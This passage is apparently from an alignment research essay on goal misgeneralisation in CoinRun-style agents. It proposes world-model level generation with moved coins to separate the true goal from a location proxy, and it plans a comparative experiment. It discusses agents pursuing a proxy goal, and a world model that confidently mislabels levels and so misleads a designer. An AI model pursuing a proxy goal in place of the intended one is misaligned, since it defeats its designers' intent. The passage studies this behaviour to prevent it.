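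The filter can also pass levels it should reject. If the model confidently redraws a misplaced coin at the end of the level, its uncertainty is low and the level passes, although it no longer distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end. The designer may then believe that the list contains hundreds of levels with misplaced coins when the agent has trained on none. Evidence for such confident errors comes from language models, which are only an analogy here. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger spurious correlations in training data led to confident false answers that followed the correlation, and that existing detection methods missed them.

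ReQueST provides the closest direct evidence on how much realism to require. Its search includes a realism term that favours likely behaviour, and Reddy and colleagues varied its weight. In a car-racing game with similar training and test conditions, requiring every step to follow the model's predictions worked best. In the navigation task, where the agent started in a different place at test time, dropping the realism term was essential. However, the team had designed that task so that realistic queries would fail, and their simulated users labelled even strange situations correctly. The results show that the best setting depends on how far deployment departs from the recordings, but they don't establish which setting a level generator should use.

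The designer might ease the conflict by keeping the terrain, enemies and character close to the recordings while leaving the coin's position unconstrained. This requires knowing which feature might serve as a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume such knowledge, and one attraction of searching by regret is that it doesn't need it. When the proxy is unknown, the best place to look for it is probably the separate list of rejected high-regret levels recommended earlier. Both suggestions are untested.

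### How many real examples might be enough

One reason for optimism is that an agent may need few separating levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. The coin may not have to move far, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

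IMAC's recordings for each game came from 200 levels, so 2% would be four levels. However, these percentages are for agents trained in an exact simulator. A world model first has to learn from the real examples that a coin can be on a ledge and still give a reward, and four levels may be too few for that. Hansen and Wang found that 50 real episodes per task noticeably improved their model on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the number of levels needed could still be manageable, but they didn't test a case where the new data had to override a strong pattern in the old data.

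Once the model handles a few misplaced coins correctly, it can easily produce many more examples by combining them with terrain and enemies from the other recordings. The generator can then concentrate on the combinations where the agent still goes the wrong way. This would give a world model an advantage over replaying the recorded examples. The ACCEL runs that moved the cheese show how much such a generator can achieve, provided that reaching the moved cheese still earns the reward.

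Starting with small displacements may help, since a coin slightly left of its usual place is closer to the data. The maze evidence is mixed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese to a region around the corner, regret-based training sometimes produced agents that found it anywhere, while random sampling did badly for every size of region. Langosco and colleagues, who used random levels, found that agents in a similar maze kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

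Examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy may also be useful without rewards. *CoinRun* describes a method called ACE that kept learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information, and reports that its agent learned the correct goal. Unlabelled video of misplaced coins could at least teach a world model to leave the coins where they are.

The timing of these levels in training may matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach one coloured shape and then, in most cases, another. Agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents also valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. If locations behave like colours and shapes, an agent that spends its early training on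 ordinary CoinRun levels may keep favouring the right-hand end after misplaced coins appear. That would be a reason to include separating levels from the start, although phasing in generated levels gradually worked better in the DRED experiments, where the concern was realism.

A group that can already run IMAC could test directly whether such training reduces goal misgeneralisation. It could train one world model on standard CoinRun recordings and others on the same amount of data, including four, 20 or 50 levels where the coin has been moved. Inside each model, it could train agents on random and on regret-selected episodes, with and without an uncertainty filter, and then test them in the real game with moved coins. The comparison should include how often an agent that can't see the coin touches it by accident, because without that baseline a score of 59% could look like partial success.
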